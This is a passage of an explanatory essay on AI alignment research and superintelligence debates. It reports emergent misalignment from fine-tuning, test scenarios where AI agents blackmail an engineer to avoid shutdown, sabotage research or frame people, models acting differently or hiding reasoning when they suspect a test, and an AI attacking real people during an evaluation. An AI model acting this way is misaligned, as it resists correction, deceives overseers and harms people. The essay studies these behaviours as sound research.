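The researchers measured this misalignment with eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harmfulness, and the researchers left out incoherent answers. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, while the fine-tuned version gave them 20 per cent of the time. The rate was about 50 per cent for the more recent GPT-4.1, and the effect was nearly absent in weaker models. The researchers selected the questions, so these rates don't show how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary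 use.

The controls suggest that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. Models trained on secure code did not become hostile. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the users in the examples had asked for it, perhaps for a security class. Models fine-tuned to obey harmful requests did so without showing the same broad misalignment. According to a referee's summary in the journal's *Peer Review File*, the effect also did not appear when a model saw insecure code only in its prompt.

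Another version of the experiment used numbers instead of code. The researchers instructed a model to be evil and had it continue number sequences. They then removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the resulting sequences, about 15,000 in all, which often included numbers such as 666 and 911. GPT-4o also gave misaligned answers after this training, mostly when the questions had a format like that of the training data. A search of that data for harmful advice would have found none, because it contained only numbers.

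Betley and colleagues write that the original finding surprised even researchers in the field. *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), an Intelligibberish blog summary of later work, describes a survey in which AI safety experts failed to predict the result.

Several teams have since looked for the cause. Miles Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for features that fine-tuning had strengthened, and found one they called a "toxic persona". A language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of character. A malicious character might write flawed code without a warning, so training on such code can lower the error by strengthening that character everywhere. Intelligibberish reports that this broad change fits the training examples better than a narrow one and is more robust, which would explain why gradient descent tends to find it.

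*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead attributes the effect to narrow fine-tuning wearing away a model's earlier safety training. This can't fully explain it, because Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which has learned only to predict text and has no safety training to lose. However, they had to put their questions inside a programming task, because this model otherwise answered everything with code.

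The experiment supports Yudkowsky and Soares on one point, because a small amount of training changed a model's behavior far outside the subject of the training, and the experts did not predict this. But the fine-tuned models were not pursuing a hidden goal. Their harmful answers were scattered over many subjects, and Betley and colleagues caution that their test questions may not predict harm in practice.

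Researchers also found partial remedies within months. Wang and colleagues saw the effect only when at least 75 per cent of the examples were insecure, and a little further training on good examples, even from an unrelated field, reduced it considerably. They learned this by experiment, as LeCun would have expected given his argument in the dispute over alchemy, but only after someone had found the problem by accident.

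### Which alignment training carries over

If a bad lesson can spread through a model, a good one might too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic with older Claude models. They used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the agent reads a company's emails and learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

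The researchers gave extra training of different kinds to Claude Sonnet 4 and compared how often it misbehaved after each. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Amount | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI declines to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more of the AI's ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
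| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

About 10,000 examples of correct behaviour, in situations very like the test, had surprisingly little effect. Examples in which the AI also explained its values worked much better. The conversations in which the AI advised users worked as well as the largest set, with about a twenty-eighth of the text, although they looked quite unlike the test, where the AI has to act itself instead of only talking about a person's problem.

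The quality of the answers accounted for most of the difference. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories weren't about blackmail.

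Other training, which used dilemmas like those in the test, reduced misbehaviour in the test but not in separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues regard such training as risky because it removes a symptom that would have alerted the developers while leaving most of the problem in place.

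They think the original failure came from a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations. When Claude had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. As evidence, they found that the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. But they don't fully understand why their methods work, and they acknowledge that this limits how well they can predict the effects in new settings.

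Seven months later Lindsey, also at Anthropic, was less encouraging. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from Kutasov and colleagues, who were reporting the best of many attempts. Training on insecure code affected behaviour much more widely than anyone wanted, while the effects of good training often don't spread far enough. Developers can find out which has happened by testing the finished model, but they can't yet predict it reliably.

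### Tests that a model may recognise

Testing a finished model works less well if the model can tell it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people oversee AI are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

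This figure measures how often the model considered the possibility. It does not show that the model behaved better as a result, or that it would behave badly in use. To estimate the risk in use, people also need to know how often the model suspects a test in real runs and how much that suspicion changes its behaviour. In a made-up example, a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs when it suspects nothing and in 0.1 per cent when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test runs but only 10 per cent of real ones, testers will measure a rate of about 0.14 per cent, while the rate in use will be 0.91 per cent, almost seven times as high. If the model behaves the same way whatever it suspects, its suspicion will not create a gap between the two rates.

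In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) draws the same distinction between noticing a test and acting differently because of it. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during its audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. But Anthropic published almost nothing about how the choices changed, so, as cheema points out, outsiders can't tell whether the audits made the model look better or worse than it is.

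Some evidence suggests that a model can look better behaved when it recognises that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to zero. When Lindsey's team weakened the patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test, some of the misbehaviour came back. The perfect score therefore came partly from test awareness, though Sonnet 4.5's training on similar dilemmas probably contributed. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has found that its agents write down much less of their reasoning when told they are being monitored.

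Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse, because a model that believes nobody is real may take less care. This happened in some of the 2026 incidents, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, give a reason not to excuse every bad result this way. They studied an AISI test in which Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In simulated reruns, the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence whatever the model writes about simulations. Good conduct is weaker evidence, since a model that has recognised a test may behave well only for that reason.

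### Drugs, boilers and a hydrogen bomb

People rely on many things they can't fully explain. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still don't fully understand how they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not explain its main effect until 1971. Airlines can't read a pilot's brain either, so they trust pilots because of their training, tests and record.

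Researchers can establish that a drug works without knowing how it works, by choosing at random which patients get it. In 1948 British researchers reported a trial of the antibiotic streptomycin in 107 patients with tuberculosis. They randomly assigned 55 patients to streptomycin and 52 to bed rest alone, so apart from the treatment, the two groups differed only by chance. After six months, 4 of the patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of those on bed rest alone.

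Trials can also give a probable upper limit on how often an unseen danger occurs. If a side effect strikes a fraction p of patients, the chance that it strikes none of n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000, the chance of no cases among 3,000 patients is about 5 per cent. A trial of that size with no cases is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000. Developers can use the same calculation for AI, but a model that answers 100 million requests a day could meet this standard and still misbehave almost 100,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the trial resembles real use.

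Thalidomide shows how dangerous a poorly understood drug can be when testing is inadequate. A German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, after tests in which rodents tolerated enormous doses. Pregnant women took it for nausea, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations before it was withdrawn in the early 1960s. Governments responded by demanding much better tests, including tests for harm to unborn children. These made medicine safer about half a century before scientists identified, in 2010, the protein through which thalidomide causes the malformations.

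Boilers became safer in a similar way. In the early nineteenth century engineers disagreed about why they exploded, and some blamed hydrogen released when water broke down on hot metal. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia investigated in the 1830s, partly by bursting boilers on purpose, and found that an ordinary build-up of pressure was enough to burst one. Explosions continued because many owners were careless. In 1905 a boiler at a shoe factory in Massachusetts exploded and killed 58 people. The state soon set rules for the construction and inspection of boilers, and American engineers published a national code in 1915. Explosions became much rarer, even as boiler pressures kept rising.

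The engineers who wrote that code had no theory of how cracks spread through metal, so they required a boiler to be several times stronger than its normal pressure demanded. Inspectors could test one by filling it with cold water and raising the pressure well above normal. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or crack instead of exploding. AI developers try to do something similar when they test agents in sealed environments, but they have no unit for measuring a safety margin, so they can't require a model to be several times as trustworthy as its work demands.

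The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb, had far more theory than the boiler engineers. They expected an explosion of about 6 megatons when they tested it at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, but it reached 15. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, the reaction produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers expected the more plentiful lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing, but the bomb's very fast neutrons split it too, which released tritium and more neutrons. Radioactive dust fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat outside the official danger zone, and one of the boat's crew died that September.

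Castle Bravo shows how large a surprise one omission can cause, even for people who understand most of a machine. It doesn't show that theory is useless, since a more complete theory would have included the missing reaction. Supporters of trial and error would point out that testing revealed the error, but the test that revealed it also caused the accident.

### When trial and error is enough

Trial and error worked for boilers because people could survive each failure and learn from it. Engineers could also repeat realistic tests, and a boiler behaves the same whether or not an inspector is there. Other machines meet these conditions less well.

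| | Are failures small? | Are realistic tests repeatable? | Does behaviour stay the same in tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Yes, each one is local | Yes | Yes |
| Drugs | Usually, if doctors notice the harm early | Yes, with thousands of patients | Mostly, though bacteria can evolve resistance |
| Castle Bravo | No | Only a few times, at great expense | Yes |
| AI models of 2026 | Mostly, so far | Partly, though new models keep replacing the old | Not reliably |
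| A machine that could take over the world | No | No | Nobody knows |

Streptomycin shows why the last column matters even in medicine. After five years, 32 of the treated patients in the 1948 trial had died, compared with 35 of the others, so most of the early benefit had gone. The bacteria in many of the treated patients had become resistant. Doctors later overcame this by combining drugs, which they again learned to do from trials. Unlike bacteria, however, a language model has been trained on text about AI tests and can recognise one.

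The record so far supports trial and error for current AI. The Anthropic researcher evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current models "pretty well aligned", although nobody can fully explain them. The 2026 incidents did limited damage, and developers could investigate them and change their methods. If AI improves in small steps, developers may find each generation's faults while the harm is still tolerable. But evhub remains very worried about future models, and the essay is mainly about why.

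The bottom row of the table is part of the reason for this worry. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could succeed in acting against people. Developers can safely test a powerful machine only in situations where it has no chance of succeeding, and a machine that understood this might behave well until its chances improved. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people would have to get the first decisive attempt right.

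Carlsmith is more hopeful. He wants developers to make sure that an AI follows instructions in safe situations and isn't just pretending to. They would then study how behaviour carries over between kinds of situation, until they had good reason to trust their predictions of what the AI would do in a dangerous one. This requires a science of how trained models generalise, which is less demanding than a theory of intelligence. The work on insecure code and on Claude's ethical reasoning is an early part of that science.

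*Returning to ARC*, an essay on strategies for AI safety research, warns that an AI's actions may at some point become so complicated that people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Safeguards that depend on people's judgment, such as monitoring and better training, would then tend to fail together, possibly before AI became superhuman in most fields. Using many imperfect safeguards helps much less if the same cause can defeat all of them.

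Developers already have to decide how far to trust their experience with earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout its models is very unlikely, partly because of what the company has seen in earlier ones. It also lists limitations, including that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Emergent misalignment is a small example. Anyone who had trained only weaker models on the insecure code would have seen almost no effect, and would have had little reason to expect misalignment in half of GPT-4.1's answers.

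## Is intelligence one quantity that can keep growing?

Anthropic's warning that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale is about models somewhat more capable than today's. People who forecast superintelligence extend the trend much further, and they usually treat intelligence as a single quantity. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom drew it as a line that runs from a mouse, past the village idiot and Einstein, to machines far beyond them. Several critics argue that no such line exists. If they are right, it may make no sense to ask whether a machine is more intelligent than a person, or how fast its intelligence is growing.

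### The ladder and its critics

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly lists five assumptions behind the belief that superhuman AI will arrive soon. He counters each with a claim he thinks has more evidence.

| Assumption | Kelly's answer |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
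| People will build a general-purpose intelligence like their own | People don't have general-purpose minds, and AI won't either |
| Silicon can reproduce human intelligence | Cost will limit how closely other materials can imitate human thought |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | Every dimension of intelligence is finite |
| A superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

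Kelly compares Bostrom's line to the old idea of a ladder of evolution, with fish below reptiles and people at the top. Biologists reject that ladder because cockroaches and bacteria have been evolving for as long as people have. Kelly thinks intelligence has no ladder either. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person can do, but it is dim in other ways. Nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly likewise expects many machines to beat people at something but none to beat them at everything, because an engineer who improves one ability has to give up some of another.

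Such trade-offs are real among designs with the same resources, but a human brain runs on about 20 watts and a data centre can use millions of times as much. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a nineteenth-century sceptic, who could reasonably ask why anyone would expect a single device to let people talk to friends, play music, read books and do difficult calculations. Language models have since combined many abilities that used to need separate programs. A dedicated chess program still beats language models at chess, as Kelly would predict, but an AI agent can run the chess program.

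In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) objects that Bostrom writes equations for intelligence as if it were one potentially infinite quantity. Davis thinks Bostrom's argument depends on this simplification, especially his expectation that machines will go quickly from human level to far beyond. Davis also doubts that more intelligence always brings more power. Brains grew enormously between the first small animals and the apes without giving any species control of the planet. A supercomputer might likewise be more intelligent than people without controlling them, just as elephants don't control mice.

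The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom never wrote that intelligence can be infinite. The correction is fair, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the equations. Davis's argument that extra speed only saves time is weaker. He says a slow machine can do whatever a fast one can if people are willing to wait, but often they can't. If defenders need ten days to find a flaw that an attacker finds in one, the attacker gets in. Kelly himself stresses that speed can be a matter of life and death.

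In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, who created the popular neural network library Keras, argued that a mind works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, might not survive more than a few days. He thought improving a brain by itself would achieve little, just as a faster conveyor belt doesn't speed up a whole factory. Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems.

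Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepts the theorem but thinks it hardly matters, because the real world is much more orderly than a random selection of possible problems. He illustrates this with coin tosses. Suppose a possibly unfair coin has come up heads M times and tails N times. Laplace's rule of succession, an old rule of probability, puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

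(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 chance that the next toss is heads. Someone who always assumes a 73 per cent chance of heads will do slightly better than Laplace's rule if the coin really has that bias, but much worse with most other coins. Laplace's rule is therefore more general, and a person is more general still. If the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person soon spots the pattern and predicts every toss. None of these methods beats chance across all possible sequences, but in a world with patterns, some work in far more situations than others.

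The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a machine that is more general than people. Chollet's remarks about bodies and upbringing show that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but a machine might need only three days of it, instead of the decades a person needs.

In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the critics that intelligence isn't a single scale and that progress may run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they point out that animal intelligence isn't a single scale either, and people still outdo chimpanzees by a huge margin. People keep chimpanzees in zoos, even though one young chimpanzee became famous for remembering the positions of briefly displayed numbers better than university students could. Yudkowsky and Soares think a similar gap could open between machines and people. The comparison shows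 that minds can be very unequal even when intelligence has many dimensions, but it doesn't show that there is another gap ahead.

### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. It gives every agent a single score, so it shows what a single scale would require. The score of an agent π is

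Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. In each environment, the agent acts and receives observations and rewards.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so it is larger for more complicated environments. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra digit, so doing well in a simple environment adds much more to an agent's score than doing well in a complicated one.

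The difficulty is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a bargaining game. Agent A earns 0.8 in the maze and 0.2 at bargaining, and agent B earns 0.4 in the maze and 0.9 at bargaining. In a language with handy commands for mazes, the program for the maze is 1 digit long and the program for the bargaining game is 3. In a language designed for bargaining, the lengths are reversed.

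| Language | Weight of maze | Weight of bargaining | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to mazes | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.425 | 0.3125 |
| Suited to bargaining | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A scores as more intelligent in one language and B in the other, though neither agent has changed. The full formula, with infinitely many environments, has the same problem. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved that a suitable choice of language can bring any computable agent's score close to the maximum or minimum. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. The measure also can't be calculated exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment.

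But if one agent scores higher than another in every environment, no choice of language can reverse their ranking. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is close to this, since it requires a machine to beat the best people in practically every field and doesn't mention a total score. So "smarter than humans" can have a clear meaning even if Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions. To rule out superintelligence, he has to show that nobody can build a machine that beats people on nearly all of them, and his case for that depends on trade-offs between them.

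### Pinker and Alexander in 2026

Pinker has argued for years that superintelligence is a confused idea. In 2022 Aaronson asked him about the general factor. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of this shared variation. Pinker defends it as a measure of differences between people, but told Aaronson it was "completely irrelevant to AI". He compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a more powerful engine may well have a better sound system too, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and imagining a much higher rating won't help anyone build a better car. He added that simple programs from the 1970s could already beat people at parts of an IQ test, such as recalling strings of digits, but that this didn't help cure cancer.

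On 20 September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks AI may wipe out humanity, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates a spectator sport. He argued in the letter that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power, which they extend from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and is limited by what it can learn about the world through observation and experiment.

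Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, which argues mainly from OpenAI's successive GPT models. He writes that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will surpass people. He also accuses Pinker of underestimating AI at every stage. In 2022, GPT-3 had trouble working out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Pinker guessed that larger models would still get such questions wrong, while Alexander predicted that they would get them right, as GPT-4 easily could.

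Pinker was wrong about that, but Alexander makes his record look slightly worse than it is. For example, he criticises Pinker for saying of AI in 2023, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", but someone can doubt that and still expect AI to improve. The argument from the GPT models also has a gap, because a series can keep rising without ever reaching a given level, as 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on never reaches 1. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but replies that nobody has a compelling reason to expect this to happen just below human level.

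Alexander then used the general factor to argue against Pinker. He cited studies of rats, primates and birds as evidence that it exists in animals as well as people. He added that the AI models best at translating are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without specific training in those skills.

Pinker answered on 23 November in an essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). He begins with "AI 2027", a 2025 forecast that Alexander helped to write, in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. He notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026) sums up Pinker's view of intelligence as "a mechanism, not an elixir" in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice that awards points to each man.

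Pinker is right that intelligence needs a mechanism, but a mechanism can be general, as the digital computer is. In 2022 he could still point out that AI's successes came from engineers working on one problem at a time, as with self-driving cars. This doesn't describe language models well, because their developers train a single network on text about almost everything. His point about observation and experiment is stronger, because even a perfectly general mechanism can't establish facts without access to the necessary evidence.

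### A general factor in animals and machines

The animal studies support Alexander less than he suggests. In a 2011 study, Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland counted reports of five kinds of behaviour in 62 primate species, including tool use, deception and learning from others. They adjusted for how much researchers had studied each species, but did not test the animals themselves. Species with many reports of one behaviour tended to have many of the others. A single dimension accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation.

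In a 2014 study, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species, but they used only two tasks, both of which measured self-control. In one, the animal could see food inside a clear tube and had to go round to an open end instead of reaching straight for it. Because both tasks tested the same ability, the results cannot establish a general factor. Species with larger brains generally did better, but in 2016 another team found that ravens, with far smaller brains, did about as well as great apes on the tube task.

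Those studies compare species, while the human general factor is about differences between individuals. Louis Matzel and colleagues looked for the same thing in mice in 2003. They gave 56 mice five learning tasks and found a factor that explained 38 per cent of the variation. This is less impressive than it sounds, because with five completely unrelated tests a single dimension would still explain 20 per cent. If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one, the main dimension explains a share of

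(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

For five tests, 38 per cent corresponds to a correlation of only a little over 0.2. In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations from animal studies and found an average of 0.185. They considered this fairly weak support for general intelligence in animals.

The pattern is much stronger in language models. In 2023, David Ilić analysed the scores of 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and found a general factor that explained 85 per cent of the variation. The following year, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues studied about 80 models on standard benchmarks and found that one dimension explained roughly 80 per cent of the variation, and three explained about 97 per cent. Ryan Burnell and colleagues examined 29 models on 27 tasks and thought a single factor was too simple. Three factors fitted their data better: reasoning, comprehension and basic language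 modelling.

These percentages are high partly because the samples mixed small networks with far larger ones, and almost every score improves with size. If someone measured the height, weight and reading ability of children between the ages of 3 and 15, a single dimension would explain most of the variation, and it would mainly reflect age. For language models, the equivalent of age is the amount of data and computing power used in training. Many models on the leaderboard were slightly altered copies of one another, so that sample was less varied than its size suggests. None of the studies included a chess program, which would have failed almost every test.

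This still supports Alexander's practical point. Developers who spend more on training get better results on many tests at once, even if nobody can say what the general factor is. But these results don't show whether abilities the tests leave out will improve at the same rate.

### The intelligence explosion

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described how machine intelligence might grow very suddenly. He imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, it could design an even better machine, which could then do the same. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

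Whether this would happen depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose the first doubling of a machine's research ability takes 12 months. Each doubling lets the machine work twice as fast, but the next doubling takes k times as much work, so it takes k/2 times as long as the one before.

| k | Months for each of the first four doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | Just under 4 years |
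| 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 3 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | About 113 years |

When k is 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 48 months. This is physically impossible, so some limit would have to stop the doublings. Returns diminish in every row of the table, because each doubling takes more work than the last. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they are steep enough.

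The philosopher David Thorstad thinks an explosion is unlikely. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, and that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance. Much of the evidence for the first point comes from economics. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the number of components on a computer chip as it did in the early 1970s. But chips doubled about 20 times over that period, so each doubling took only about 15 per cent more work than the last. In the table, that would be a k of 1.15, which is low enough for an explosion. No explosion happened, because chips with twice as many components didn't make their designers twice as fast. Bottlenecks are therefore a better argument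 against an explosion than the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Chollet also argued that bottlenecks limit self-improvement. He wrote that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts hold it back, and that science has made only linear progress despite a huge growth in resources. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks, because people find ways round them. He broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science, but blamed human bureaucracy, which a single machine might not have. He still expected bottlenecks to matter a lot, and guessed that making AI researchers think a thousand times faster might speed up progress only fiftyfold.

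Whether progress looks linear or exponential can also depend on the unit. On the usual scale for rating chess players, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. A program that gains 50 points a year improves linearly in points, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a third every year. Sam Altman wrote in 2025 that the intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, every tenfold increase in resources would add the same amount of intelligence. Brock (2026) objects in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that nobody has ever justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. Without an agreed unit, it is more useful to ask how long AI takes to do a particular kind of research.

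### Data, experiments and the pace of research

Sebastian Benthall, a researcher who has studied the ethics of data, raised a different objection in 2017. To achieve its goals, a machine has to predict the results of its actions. Benthall used a mathematical model of reasoning to argue that a machine can improve its predictions only so far by modifying itself, because they also depend on data.

For example, if a coin of unknown bias is in fact close to fair, an estimate of its chance of heads will typically be off by about 5 percentage points after 100 tosses and about 2.5 points after 400. An observer who knows nothing else about the coin can't do much better than this by thinking harder.

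How much this matters depends on the field. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself in three days to play Go far better than any person, because it could produce its own data by playing against itself. AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from about 170,000 structures that scientists had already published. There was much more to learn from that data than people had managed to extract. Particle physics is at the other extreme. Kelly argues that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

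AI research falls in between. An AI can run experiments on other networks without leaving the data centre, but the experiments take computing power and time. Suppose programming takes up 60 per cent of the time on a project, and AI makes the programming ten times as fast. The project then takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of its former time, so it is only a little over twice as fast. To speed it up much further, AI would also have to take over choosing the experiments or find ways to learn as much from smaller ones.

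Measurements from early 2026 differed widely, even for programming. METR had found in 2025 that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had saved them time. In February 2026 it reported that returning programmers took about 18 per cent less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI.

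That month, Anthropic published a survey in which 16 of its staff estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent. METR's programmers had misjudged the effect in 2025, so these estimates may be far off. Both sets of figures are also old for this field, since agents could do far longer jobs on their own by the end of 2026. They show that AI was probably already speeding up some of the work, but not whether each improvement will make the next one faster.

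### Where the limit might be

Even if an intelligence explosion would run into limits, they might be far above human ability. But Kelly asks what evidence there is that people aren't already at the maximum. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell reports that Chollet has given a reason to think they are near it. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in turning experience into models that work in new situations. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which can't go much further once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere.

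Towell accepts that people learn efficiently from few examples but doubts that this makes them nearly optimal in general. He argues that people can consider only about seven items at once. A notebook doesn't remove this limit, because it stores more items without letting anyone think about more of them together. Proteins fold through thousands of simultaneous interactions, which he thinks is why people failed for decades to predict their shapes while AlphaFold succeeded.

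One piece of evidence for Chollet's view has become weaker. People score about 85 per cent on ARC, a set of visual puzzles he designed to test this kind of efficiency, and for years AI systems did much worse. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model reached 87.5 per cent, but it used an enormous amount of computing power, which does not suggest efficiency.

Different tasks have different limits. Any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine will ever play it better. Chess can be played much better than humans play it, and modern programs beat the world champion easily. In weather forecasting, tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until they ruin the forecast, so even an extremely intelligent forecaster could not say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon three months from now.

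Many abilities are probably more like chess. Aaronson points out that the human brain had to fit through the birth canal, be light enough to carry around and run on very little energy. Advanced mathematics didn't help our ancestors survive, so evolution didn't select for it. Nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second at most, while signals in optical fibre travel more than a million times as fast. It would be a strange coincidence if the abilities of an animal with these constraints were usually close to the limits of what is physically possible.

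Chollet argued that exceptionally intelligent people don't take over the world or solve every great problem, so a superhuman AI wouldn't either. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are too similar to one another for this to tell us much. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times the usual size, and it did not run thousands of times faster. An observer of chimpanzees could have used the same reasoning to conclude that no human would ever walk on the Moon, since even the cleverest chimpanzees never built a rocket.

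Yudkowsky also warns against assuming that something is harmless because it has limits. A supernova isn't infinitely hot, but no protective suit would let anyone survive one. The limit on intelligence could be far above human level, but not necessarily in every field. For example, predicting how a government or a crowd will behave next year may be more like forecasting the weather than playing chess.

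## Could a superintelligence bring about a world without harm?

Much of the hope that AI will end disease and poverty comes from the people who run AI companies. Their essays and interviews contain bold forecasts, but also more reservations than their critics usually mention.

### What the optimists have promised

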